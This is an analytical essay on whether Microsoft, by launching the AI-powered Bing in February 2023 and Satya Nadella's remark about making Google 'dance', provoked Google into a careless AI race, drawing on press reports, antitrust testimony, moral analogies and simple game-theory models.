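# Deliberately provoking a rival into an AI race: does it make a firm more to blame?

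## The launch of AI-powered Bing and the remark about Google

An AI race is a contest in which firms build or release artificial intelligence faster because their rivals do, and take less care as a result. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, which dominates search, that he wanted people to know "we made them dance." The remark raises the old question of whether a party that deliberately provokes another into a risky contest is more to blame than one that simply joins in.

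### The new Bing

On 7 February 2023, at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, Microsoft showed reporters and analysts a new version of its search engine, Bing, that could write answers in full sentences, hold a conversation and draft text. It also showed a new edition of its Edge browser. Microsoft (2023) said the new Bing would use the search results to write a single answer with its sources attached, whereas the old one returned a list of links. A person planning a holiday could ask for a five-day itinerary and then keep refining it. The company opened a limited preview on desktop computers, with sample queries and a waiting list, and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks. It also said that it and OpenAI had put safeguards in place against harmful content.

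OpenAI, a San Francisco company, supplied the language model, the program that produces the text, but Microsoft put it into a search engine and used it to compete with Google. Ten weeks before the launch, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such programs famous. At the launch, Microsoft said only that Bing ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and adapted to search; by May it was naming the model as GPT-4. Microsoft's own engineers had added techniques, called Prometheus, for combining the model with Bing's index of the web. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest a further $10 billion, according to Bove's (2023) Fortune article, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*.

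Microsoft was far behind Google in search. Bove put Google's share of the search market at around 93% and Bing's at slightly over 3%, using estimates from the analytics firm StatCounter. Search Engine Land (2024), using StatCounter's figures for February 2023, put Bing's share at 2.81% worldwide and 6.35% in the United States. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that Google's search business brought in more than $162 billion in 2022, over 57% of its parent company's revenue. Microsoft's search and news advertising brought in about $12 billion, roughly 5% of the company's revenue.

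So Microsoft could take risks with search that Google could not. On a call with investors that afternoon, which Microsoft published as *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, described the firm as "a very small share player," and her colleague Phil Ockenden valued each extra percentage point of the search advertising market at $2 billion. But few searchers switched to Bing. By January 2024 its worldwide share had risen about 0.6 percentage points to 3.43%, according to Search Engine Land.

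### What Nadella said

On stage, Nadella announced a new day for search, and then a race. Reporters who were there differ on whether he said "a race" or "the race." GeekWire quotes him as saying "A race starts today in terms of what you can expect." Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*, Semafor, and Nieva, Konrad and Cai (2023) in Forbes all have "The race starts today." In the Forbes article, the line is followed by a promise to "move fast" and bring out new things every day. In *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, a CNBC interview from the same day, Fortt repeated "the race starts today" to Nadella, who did not correct it.

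More witnesses reported "the", but "a" appears in the longest version of the sentence. That is some reason to trust it, since a reporter who kept the awkward end of a quotation probably didn't change the beginning. The speaker may also have said something close to both. In either wording, he announced a race that began that day.

The more famous remark came a few hours later in an interview with the technology site The Verge, *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*. Its editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, said that Microsoft and Google had been on fairly calm terms and asked whether attacking Google's most important product would change that. Nadella praised Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped that, given Microsoft's innovation, "they will definitely want to come out and show that they can dance." He continued: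 "And I want people to know that we made them dance." Bove's article in Fortune has the same words. Nadella added that he thought "that'll be a great day," which Business Insider quotes but most retellings omit.

People often quote Nadella as saying that he wanted to "make Google dance," but this is a paraphrase, and the phrase does not occur in the interview. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) puts it in quotation marks, as does Holmes's *Microsoft CEO Says AI ‘Vicious Cycle’ Will Boost Google* in The Information. Any argument about Microsoft's aim has to start from Nadella's actual words, because he expressed a hope about what Google would want to do and then a wish for the credit, while the paraphrase sounds like a plan.

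### The order of events

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **The following weeks.** Pichai declares a "code red" inside Google and, as Nieva and colleagues reported, brings back the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin to review its AI strategy.
- **23 January 2023.** Microsoft announces its new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.
- **Early February.** Pichai tells investors that Google will release its latest AI to the public "very soon," a promise that Bove (2023) recorded in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*.
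- **6 February.** Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announces Bard, Google's own chatbot. Selected testers get it first, and Pichai promises wider access "in the coming weeks."
- **7 February.** Microsoft launches the new Bing, and Nadella talks to The Verge.
- **Later that week.** Viewers find a factual error in a promotional video for Bard, and Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion in market value.
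- **21 March.** Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain, through a waiting list.

### Why a race worries people

A firm that takes the time to test an AI system properly releases it later and may lose customers to rivals that don't wait. So it cuts its testing, and its rivals notice and cut theirs. Every firm might prefer that all of them go slower, but none can bring that about by slowing down alone. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies the term to companies now trying to build AI far more capable than people. One of its examples is Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that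 can match people across most intellectual work, means putting getting there first above reducing risk. Racing therefore raises the chance of catastrophe, whatever it would otherwise have been, whether the danger is an AI that escapes human control or an obedient one in the wrong hands.

In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which the *International Agreement* paper cites, 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A chatbot attached to a search engine is far less capable than that, so the objection to the Bing launch has to be mostly about pace. Firms that learn to hurry over search may keep hurrying when their mistakes would do far more harm.

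Writers on AI safety quickly took notice of Nadella's words. On LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, the post *OpenAI/Microsoft announce "next generation language model" integrated into Bing/Edge* described Microsoft's attitude at the launch as "pretty aggressive" and aimed directly at racing with Google, and said this "seems kind of bad."

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, quoted the line about a race starting today as evidence that competitive pressure was already driving a corporate AI race. They added that the new chatbot had threatened to harm users within weeks. They also cited an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. They then compared the case with older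 industrial ones. Under pressure from imported cars in the 1960s, Ford planned to design and build a new model in 25 months. The result was the Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, quoted the line about dancing, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not use. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, appeared in TIME in March 2023. He wrote that in a sane world the head of Microsoft would not talk like that, and he took the remark as a measure of how far people were from treating the danger as seriously as it deserved.

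Neither complaint quite amounts to the charge that Microsoft deserves extra blame for provoking Google. Yudkowsky objected to a lack of seriousness. Hendrycks and colleagues, who sort the sources of AI risk by type of cause, class malicious use as intentional but the AI race as "environmental/structural," a product of the firms' situation. Nadella's remark doesn't fit that scheme well, because if a chief executive says he hopes to make a rival move, at least some of the pressure on that rival is intentional.

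### Principals, accomplices and participants

An everyday case helps define the terms. Late one night, Dana pulls up beside Lee at a red light, revs the engine and shouts that Lee's car could never keep up. When the light changes, both race down a public road. Sam, driving behind, sees them speeding and speeds up to stay with them. A friend of Dana's has parked across a side street to block other traffic.

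To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong and must answer for it, and blame comes in degrees. A principal is a party that commits the wrong itself. Dana, Lee and Sam are each principals in their own speeding, because each had a foot on the pedal. The friend in the side street is an accomplice, someone who knowingly helps or encourages another person's wrong. Sam can also be called a mere participant, because Sam races in response to the others and never set out to make anyone race. If Dana knew the road ran past a hospital, that would be an aggravating factor, a feature that increases the blame for an act that would be wrong even without it.

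Unlike Sam, Dana also provoked Lee. Provocation here means acting to make another party respond, where the response is that party's own choice. Lee could have let Dana speed off and then driven home.

Microsoft corresponds to Dana and Google to Lee, which raises two questions. The first is whether the provoker is a principal in the race as a whole. Microsoft is plainly responsible for its own haste, if it was hasty, but it is unclear whether it is also partly responsible for Google's. The second is whether the provoker is more to blame than a participant like Sam, who drove just as fast but goaded nobody. A person could answer yes to one and no to the other. They might hold that Lee alone is responsible for Lee's speeding, and still think worse of Dana for the shouting. Or they might think that Dana shares in Lee's wrong, and that the shouting adds no further blame once that share has been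 counted.

Both halves depend on there having been a wrong for the provocation to aggravate. If Microsoft took enough care before it released Bing, and nothing Google did in reply was reckless, then there was no such wrong, and Nadella's remark to The Verge was only a boast.

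## What Nadella's words show about Microsoft's aim

When Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance, he may only have been boasting. Or he may have wanted Google to respond with a better search engine, to spend its profits on defending search, or to release AI that wasn't ready. He could have had more than one of these motives. His interviews that week contain some evidence for the first three, but very little for the last, which would most trouble people who worry about an AI race.

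### A boast and a hope

When Nadella said "I want people to know," he was talking about an audience he had waited a long time to have. He told Patel that he had been working on search for twenty years. In the mid-2000s he oversaw engineering for what became Bing, according to an interview by Bloomberg's Dina Bass that TechCentral republished. He also seems to have made the remark about dancing only once. The published versions of his interviews with Bloomberg and the Financial Times include the 800-pound gorilla but not the dancing. So he probably prepared the gorilla line and added the dancing on the spot because he was pleased with the day. Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google*, on a site that covers Microsoft closely, later called his talk that month "braggadocio."

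Even if Nadella was just boasting, he could take credit for making Google "dance" only if Google responded, so he would still have expected a response and looked forward to it.

Much of what he said that week suggests that he hoped for a good contest. Just before the famous line he told Patel, "I just want us to innovate." He told Bass it was exciting that Google "will have to innovate," and that real competition in search would be fantastic for users, publishers and advertisers. He compared the moment to when Google overtook AltaVista, an earlier search engine. Earlier in the Verge interview he had described a market with several strong search engines, in which publishers got more traffic and advertisers better prices, and said, "Think about what a great day it'll be." When he later said in the same interview that making Google dance would be "a great day" too, he may well have been thinking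 of the same kind of market.

But Nadella had reason to talk this way whatever he privately believed. Microsoft was then trying to persuade regulators to let it buy the games company Activision Blizzard. When Fortt asked him about the purchase on launch day, he argued that it would make gaming more competitive. A company making that case benefits from appearing to favor competition in every market. Nadella also told Fortt that his priority was "not about dethroning anybody," and a moment later said that the money Google made on Windows computers should give Microsoft the impetus to "really go after this."

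### The race and Google's profits

The best evidence of something more calculating comes near the end of the Verge interview. Patel had pointed out that an AI answer takes more computing than an ordinary search, and that OpenAI would want its share of the proceeds. The question delighted Nadella. He said there are few opportunities where "you suddenly can start a new race" that adds daily to your gross margin (the money left from sales after the direct cost of providing the service), while "someone else has to play to protect it all." By "it all" he meant every user and all the gross margin.

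The argument depends on how unequal the two firms were. On Microsoft's call with investors that day, an analyst mentioned a couple of cents for each AI query and 10 billion searches a day. If every search cost two cents more, the whole industry would pay about $73 billion more a year. Google, with about 93% of searches, would pay roughly $68 billion, more than two-fifths of its 2022 search revenue. Bing, with 3%, would pay about $2 billion. The real bills would be far smaller, because nobody expected every search to go through a chatbot and Hood, the chief financial officer, said costs would come down. But Google's bill would still be about thirty times Microsoft's.

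Microsoft also had little to protect in search. Any user who switched from Google would bring it new revenue, even if search earned a thinner margin than before. Google could either pay to match the new features across its whole business or risk losing users.

Nadella made the same case to the Financial Times that week, in an interview that El Cronista carried in Spanish. He predicted that the gross margin in search would fall permanently. He called the contest "asymmetric" because Microsoft's margin in search was incremental, while Google had to defend all of its own. He was ready to see search earn less if that let Microsoft take business from Google. He gave two interviewers almost the same argument within days, so it is unlikely to have been a slip of the tongue. Hetzner (2023), in *Microsoft is trying to use ChatGPT to cut Google out*, reported a similar view from the investment firm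 ARK Invest, which thought Nadella might be using Bing to force Google's hand indirectly, with more than the search market at stake.

Nadella clearly saw that a response would be expensive for Google, and he liked the idea. It is less clear that he launched the new Bing to provoke one. One test is whether he would have counted the launch a failure if Google had done nothing. As a business matter he wouldn't have, because Google would have kept its margin for a while but lost users to Bing, which was what Microsoft wanted most. On the investor call, his finance executives explained how the new Bing would make money: it would attract more users, those users would search more, and advertisers would pay more for each ad. None of this required Google to respond. An analyst who expected rival products within days or weeks asked about them, and Hood replied that a small player could experiment and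 ship new features quickly, but she didn't say that Microsoft wanted those products to appear.

"Plan" is a little too strong a word, because Nadella's strategy would work whether or not Google responded. But he had noticed that Google would probably respond and that responding would hurt Google.

### Did he want Google to release AI too early?

Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that Google executives later told a court the company had tried to be slow and cautious with AI. The executives were defending Google against a monopoly charge and had an interest in playing down its strength in AI, so their account also deserves some skepticism. But if it is even roughly right, anyone who got Google to move faster was likely to make it less careful.

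Nadella had some reason to know this. Patel suggested to him that Microsoft could take a step its competitor could not, because a dominant firm faced legal and regulatory risks that Bing didn't. "That's not how I come at it," Nadella replied, and talked about making search better. Google had also announced Bard the day before, so he knew Google was already acting.

None of this shows that he wanted Google to release something unready. His comments about safety that week were about Microsoft's own products. He told Fortt that it was important to get AI out of the lab and to do it "safely," and that engineers should think about safety while they build a model, not afterwards. Schillace's email about leaving problems to be fixed later also concerned Microsoft's releases. The costly error in Bard's promotional video came to light later in the week, after the dancing remark, so it doesn't show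 that the remark was a trap. A string of bad chatbots would also have hurt Microsoft, which was asking the public to trust its own.

A person can push a rival to respond quickly, even foreseeing that a quick response will probably be a bad one, without wanting it to be bad. On the evidence, Nadella could have foreseen a bad response, but there is no sign that he hoped for one.

### What Nadella said in court

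On 2 October 2023 Nadella testified for the government in the United States Department of Justice's case against Google. The department accused Google of illegally keeping a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine on their devices. Pierce (2023), in *Satya Nadella tells a court that Bing is worse than Google*, reported that a government lawyer, Adam Severt, brought up the comment about making Google dance, and that Nadella "walked that one back a bit."

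Reports of Nadella's answer differ slightly, probably because the court allowed no electronic devices in the room. Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* (2023) quotes him as saying "let's call it the exuberance of someone who has like 3% share," and then hoping that the share might become 3.5%. Slaiman and Phillips, who followed the trial for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, report that he described the "early exuberance" of a 3% competitor. He then said that AI might make things worse for Bing, because Google could pay publishers for exclusive use of their content and nobody else would have the material to build a good AI search engine.

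Nadella had strong reasons to play the remark down. He wanted Bing to be Apple's default search engine and told the court that winning the deal would be "a game-changer." Pierce reported that he was prepared to lose up to $15 billion a year to get it, and to hide the Bing brand from Apple's users. A ruling against Google could have helped him get the deal. Google was arguing that chatbots had increased competition, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Microsoft CEO tells of power of Google*. Testimony from Nadella that Bing really had made Google dance would have helped Google's lawyers. The Information observed that he had every reason to paint the most extreme picture for the judge. Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, compared him to a basketball star who isn't too proud to flop.

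Nadella's account of Google's profits also changed. In February he presented them as a burden, because Google would have to defend them all. In October, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft CEO testifies artificial intelligence will help Google hold search monopoly* (2023), he told the judge that Google could use its profit margins to keep its lead. Both can be true, since a company with large profits has more to lose and more to spend, but each time Nadella made the point that suited the occasion.

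Nadella's testimony that Bing's share had barely moved is easy to believe, because outside measurements agreed and lying about it under oath would have been foolish. With the word "exuberance", he was admitting that he had been too hopeful about what AI would do for Bing. But none of the reports has him denying that he had wanted Google to respond, or that he had expected it to. His February interviews are better evidence of what he wanted and expected, because he gave them before he knew how things would turn out. He was selling a product then and had reasons to sound confident, but those reasons gave him no obvious motive to invent the argument about margins.

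### Why judges distrust fighting talk

Lawyers in antitrust cases often produce an executive's threats as proof of a forbidden aim, but some American judges give them no weight. Easterbrook (1989) gave the best-known explanation in an appeal, *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.* Rose Acre, a large and highly automated egg producer, had more than doubled in size by offering supermarkets low prices. Seven competitors accused it of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive rivals out and then charging monopoly prices. They had strong evidence that Rose Acre wanted to drive rivals out. Its president, David Rust, had visited a competitor named Phillip Gressell and told him, "We are going to run you out of the egg business."

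The jury awarded $9.3 million, which the law tripled. The trial judge threw out the verdict, and Easterbrook's court agreed. Easterbrook wrote that firms want to do all the business they can and crush their rivals if possible, and that customers gain when they try. An honest competitor and a predator will both say they want their rival gone, so the threat can't help a court tell them apart. The structure of the market can help. If new firms can enter easily, as they could in eggs, nobody can raise prices later to recover the losses, and "even the most vicious intent is harmless to the competitive system." Lawyers also search company files for lines that will sound nasty to a jury, and those lines mislead.

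Easterbrook gave an example of how they mislead. Rose Acre's treasurer, Lois Rust, had said that the price of its eggs had nothing to do with what they cost to produce. The competitors thought this damning, but Easterbrook thought it pointed away from predation, because a seller in a competitive market has to take the going price whatever its costs, while a predator would watch its costs closely to see how much it could afford to lose.

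His court therefore held that, in a predatory pricing case under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, intent is neither a basis for liability nor a ground for inferring that such a basis exists. He conceded that intent might in principle clear up ambiguous economic evidence in rare cases, but thought that searching for those cases would cost too much and produce too many mistakes. He acknowledged that other federal appeals courts had taken a different view. In the same opinion, he had to treat intent as relevant under a separate law on price discrimination because the Supreme Court had said it was, though Rose Acre won that part of the case for another reason.

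*Predatory Pricing and the Meaning of Intent* (1993), an article by economists, accepts that a jury looking only for a wish to harm competitors will end up punishing hard competition. But it points out that Easterbrook went further by excluding intent altogether.

A simpler reply applies to Nadella's case. Easterbrook never doubted that Rust meant what he said: "Undoubtedly Rust wanted to leave Gressell scratching in the dust." He denied only that this helped to show whether the egg prices were unlawful. The threat is still very good evidence of what Rust wanted and what he expected his prices to do to Gressell.

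Nadella's words can likewise show what he thought Google would do. They can't show that the new Bing was bad for competition, and they aren't needed for that. The passage about margins is better evidence than his remark about making Google dance, because in it he predicts that Google would have to compete, since it had everything to protect. It doesn't matter much whether he was right. The Economist's *Battle of AI business models as Google stacks up to Microsoft* later described a trillion-dollar comeback by Google, which is hardly what Nadella had in mind, but he could still have believed in 2023 that Google faced a costly fight.

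A chief executive also isn't the whole company. Hundreds of people worked on Bing, and most were presumably trying to build a good search engine. But Nadella had the authority to launch it and was speaking for Microsoft, so his reasons are the closest thing outsiders have to Microsoft's reasons.

### Provoking, and some things that resemble it

Suppose two bakeries face each other across a street. If the owner of the smaller one draws customers away by baking better bread, she outcompetes her neighbour, and she would be happiest if he never noticed. If she hangs up a sign mocking his stale loaves, she taunts him, and she succeeds as soon as passers-by laugh. If she invites him to a public tasting, she challenges him, openly asking for a response that he can decline to give. If she posts a notice promising to match any price in the street, she signals what she will do, usually to deter him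 from cutting his own prices.

Now suppose she starts opening at four in the morning, partly because she wants the big bakery, with ten times as many staff to pay, to do the same. She is provoking him, because she is trying to get him to open at four, even though the decision is his. It is still a provocation if she also sells a lot of bread at that hour.

Microsoft launched the new Bing at least partly to outcompete Google. Nadella signalled that Microsoft would move fast when he announced that a race started that day. He also challenged Google, and taunted it a little, by saying he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance. All of this would be true even if he hadn't considered how Google's response might benefit Microsoft.

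But Nadella expected Google to respond, said he hoped it would, and wanted the credit. He had also worked out that responding would cost Google far more than it cost Microsoft, and he called the contest a race. At most, the evidence supports the reading that he wanted the launch to provoke Google, but that this was not his main aim and Microsoft would have launched anyway. He wanted Google to move, probably fast, but nothing he is known to have said shows that he wanted it to be careless. Whether wanting to provoke a rival makes a firm more to blame is a separate question.

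## Whether Microsoft caused Google to race

Google had already started moving when Nadella told The Verge he wanted credit for making it dance. His remark, the launch of the new Bing, or ChatGPT might have prompted Google to move. People who retell the story often don't distinguish between the three, but much of the question can be settled from the dates alone.

### The remark, the launch and ChatGPT

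Nadella's remark came too late to have caused Google's "code red" or its announcement of Bard. Google's senior leaders had declared the code red by December 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Pichai announced Bard the day before Nadella talked to The Verge. The remark could in principle have affected something later, such as Google's decision to open Bard to the public in March, but the Bloomberg investigation covers that decision in some detail and doesn't mention the remark.

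Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February, less than 24 hours before Microsoft's event, so the launch itself could not have caused the announcement, but Google could have been reacting to a launch it expected. Danny Goodwin, in Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*, called the new Bing "perhaps the worst-kept secret" of the time. His site had reported on 4 January that Microsoft would add ChatGPT features to Bing, and on Thursday 2 February Microsoft invited one of his colleagues to a briefing in Redmond the following Tuesday. Google therefore had about a month's warning of the product and probably a few days' warning of the date.

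Google was already responding to ChatGPT before Microsoft had shown anything. On 1 February, O'Brien (2023) described in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* an internal memo, first reported by CNBC, that asked one of Google's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT." He also described growing pressure on Google to compete harder with Microsoft, so a Google executive who worried about ChatGPT that January had reason to worry about Microsoft too. Microsoft's money had also helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Microsoft therefore partly caused Google's reaction, but as OpenAI's backer, not through any challenge from Nadella.

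### What changed at Google

Google had a chatbot long before Bard. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021 and showed a limited public version, AI Test Kitchen, in 2022. Pichai said in a 2026 interview, reported by PPC Land, that the version he had seen inside the company was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had a higher standard for releasing products.

Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave O'Brien much the same explanation in November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Asked about letting people produce AI text and images en masse without controls, he said he didn't think it would "be responsible for us to be the people driving that." Google wasn't yet late when he said this, whereas executives often find a principled reason after they have fallen behind. The government gave a different reason in the antitrust trial,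 claiming that Google had held AI back to protect its monopoly.

Google then changed its standards for releasing AI products. In January 2023 The New York Times described a Google presentation about a fast-track review called the "Green Lane," which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. The Bloomberg investigation found that leaders had decided the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment." In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the reviewers that they might have to compromise. Google scores its products for readiness before release. Gennai said child safety would still need 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness," meaning the reduction of bias.

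Google employees warned against releasing Bard. One tester called it "a pathological liar." Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would end in a crash. In February an employee wrote to an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and begged the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the note. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm.

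Gennai disputes part of this. She said she added to her team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. One former product manager welcomed the code red because it got a slow company moving.

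Even allowing for those replies, Google did race, because it sped up and accepted lower standards in response to a rival. But it lowered its standards in response to ChatGPT, in December and January, before Microsoft had shown the new Bing to anyone outside the company. Bing probably added to the pressure later. People were already using it when Google released Bard in March, and by April Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices.

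### Whether Microsoft's event rushed Bard

At the antitrust trial in 2023, a government lawyer, David Dahlquist, suggested to Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president in charge of search, that Google had rushed Bard out after Microsoft announced its plans. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn't Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reported that she admitted Bard had given a wrong answer at its unveiling but denied that Google had rushed it. Bard had said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which astronomers date to 2004. "I don't think you can make that conclusion," Reid told Dahlquist, in testimony that Verdict quotes at more length. She pointed out that Microsoft's announcement had also contained several errors, and said Google had been hesitant to release the technology because it made mistakes.

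She was right that the mistake proves little, since a chatbot of that period could invent a fact even after a year of testing. The date is better evidence of a rush, and her reported answer doesn't explain it. Goodwin, who thought her denial absurd, noted that Google had no product to share on 6 February, only a promise to let trusted testers in. A company that wasn't watching its competitor would have had little reason to announce an unfinished chatbot on the eve of the competitor's event. Newsio (2023) said a week later that the announcement looked rushed to match Bing. It was reporting on a talk by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, who thought this kind of AI was still one to two years away from being truly useful to the public.

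Microsoft's event probably did hasten Google's actions, most clearly the announcement of its chatbot. Announcing it a few days early embarrassed Google and lost shareholders money, but did not give the public an untested product. The release in March did, and it is much harder to trace to Microsoft. Google moved slowly in search, where Nadella most wanted a contest. It began testing AI-written summaries on volunteers in May 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google did not introduce AI Overviews, which puts such summaries at the top of ordinary search results, until 2024.

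Pichai has denied that Nadella influenced him. When Wired asked him about the taunt in 2023, he replied with a cricket proverb about letting the bat do the talking and said Google was "still being deliberate where we need to be," OnMSFT reported. In May 2024 he told Bloomberg that one way to do the wrong thing is to listen to noise and end up "playing to someone else's dance music," according to The American Bazaar. Business Today (2024) reported that he also said AI had been Google's focus since 2016. These denials are weak evidence, since few chief executives would admit that a competitor was dictating their decisions.

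A remark he made at a conference in autumn 2025 is more useful. "In a different world," he said, "we would've probably launched our chatbot maybe a few months down the line" (Fortune, 2025). According to NDTV, he added that Google's chatbot had still had a lot of issues, and that ChatGPT's arrival excited him because he knew "the window had shifted." He didn't make clear when the "few months" would have started. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, Google would have launched a chatbot at about the time it launched Bard, so competition hardly changed the date. If he was counting from Bard's release, Google lost some months of testing because of competition. The first reading seems more natural, because he was explaining how OpenAI had launched before Google. On either reading, he was describing the effect of ChatGPT, not Bing.

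In December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red", this time over competition from Google. The strength of Google's product worried him, and there is no sign that a taunt was needed as well.

### A two-firm example

A small game helps show when a challenge could matter. Suppose Google and Microsoft each choose whether to be careful or fast. The numbers represent how well each firm does by its own standards, excluding any harm to the public.

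| | Microsoft is careful | Microsoft is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Google is careful** | Google 4, Microsoft 4 | Google 0, Microsoft 3 |
| **Google is fast** | Google 3, Microsoft 0 | Google 2, Microsoft 2 |

If Google knew that Microsoft would be careful, it would be careful too, and get 4 instead of 3. If it knew that Microsoft would be fast, it would be fast, and get 2 instead of 0. Usually it doesn't know, so it has to guess. Call the chance that Microsoft goes fast *q*. Then:

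- Being careful is worth 4 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q*, which is 4 − 4*q*.
- Being fast is worth 3 × (1 − *q*) + 2 × *q*, which is 3 − *q*.

Care is at least as good as speed when 4 − 4*q* ≥ 3 − *q*, or when *q* is at most one third. Suppose Google at first sees a one-in-five chance that Microsoft will go fast. Care is worth 3.2 and speed 2.8, so Google stays careful. Then Microsoft's chief executive announces on a stage that a race starts today, and Google raises its estimate to one half. Now care is worth 2 and speed 2.5, so Google goes fast. The announcement has changed only what Google expects, yet both firms may well end up with 2 instead of 4.

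Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the general rule in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A firm has reason to stay careful if it has enough trust that its rival will too, and the payoffs determine how much trust is enough. They warned that trust can spiral down, because a firm that sees a rival lose trust in it should trust that rival less in return. On their account, what a company reveals about its intentions matters a good deal because its rivals use it to decide how careful to be.

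If the reward for being the only fast firm rises from 3 to 5, speed is worth 5 − 3*q* to Google and care is still worth 4 − 4*q*, so speed is always better, by 1 + *q*. Google therefore goes fast however much it trusts Microsoft, and a challenge doesn't change its choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The original game, with a reward of 3, is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other not to run off after a hare.

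There is a range between the two. With a reward of 3.5, Google will tolerate at most a one-in-five chance that Microsoft goes fast, and with a reward of 4, it will tolerate no chance of that.

Even in the stag hunt, most challenges make no difference, because a challenge changes Google's choice only if it raises Google's estimate of the chance that Microsoft will race from below one-third to above it. If the estimate rises from 10% to 30%, Google stays careful. If it rises from 60% to 90%, Google was already racing.

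### Which game fits 2023

Until ChatGPT appeared, Google behaved like a player in the stag hunt. It had a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but mostly kept it from the public while no big competitor had one on the market. If being the only fast firm had been worth 5 to Google, it should have released LaMDA fully then. Perhaps its reasons for waiting were less noble than Ghahramani's, and it feared for its advertising or its reputation. But those fears would also have made going fast alone less attractive, so they too suggest a stag hunt.

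Microsoft, by contrast, had so little to protect in search that it may well have preferred being the only fast firm to a market in which nothing changed. So it makes sense to set its payoff for going fast alone at 5 in the table and leave Google's at 3. Microsoft then goes fast whatever it expects Google to do. Google would have liked both to be careful, but it can work out that Microsoft will go fast, so it does too. In this mixed game, Microsoft's speed is the reason for Google's. The public challenge still adds nothing, because Google could infer Microsoft's incentives from its market share without hearing them from Nadella.

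OpenAI isn't in the table, and it had already gone fast. By the end of January 2023, with ChatGPT in use and a new Bing expected, Google's estimate must have been well over one third. The time when news of a rival's intentions could have moved Google from careful to fast was the previous December, and that news came from OpenAI.

More elaborate models support the same conclusion. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop a technology, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. In one pattern of play, the firm that is ahead sometimes stops to let safety catch up, but the firm that is behind always races. Google was behind that winter in the sense that mattered to it, because it had no public chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar model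 by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms can keep racing endlessly if the risk of shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. Neither Microsoft nor Google thought a search chatbot could cause a disaster on that scale, so they lacked the fear that might have slowed them both.

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, which it describes as a central belief of people who want to race. One of its reasons is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If that is right, a firm that goes fast can't treat its rival's speed as a given, because it helps cause that speed.

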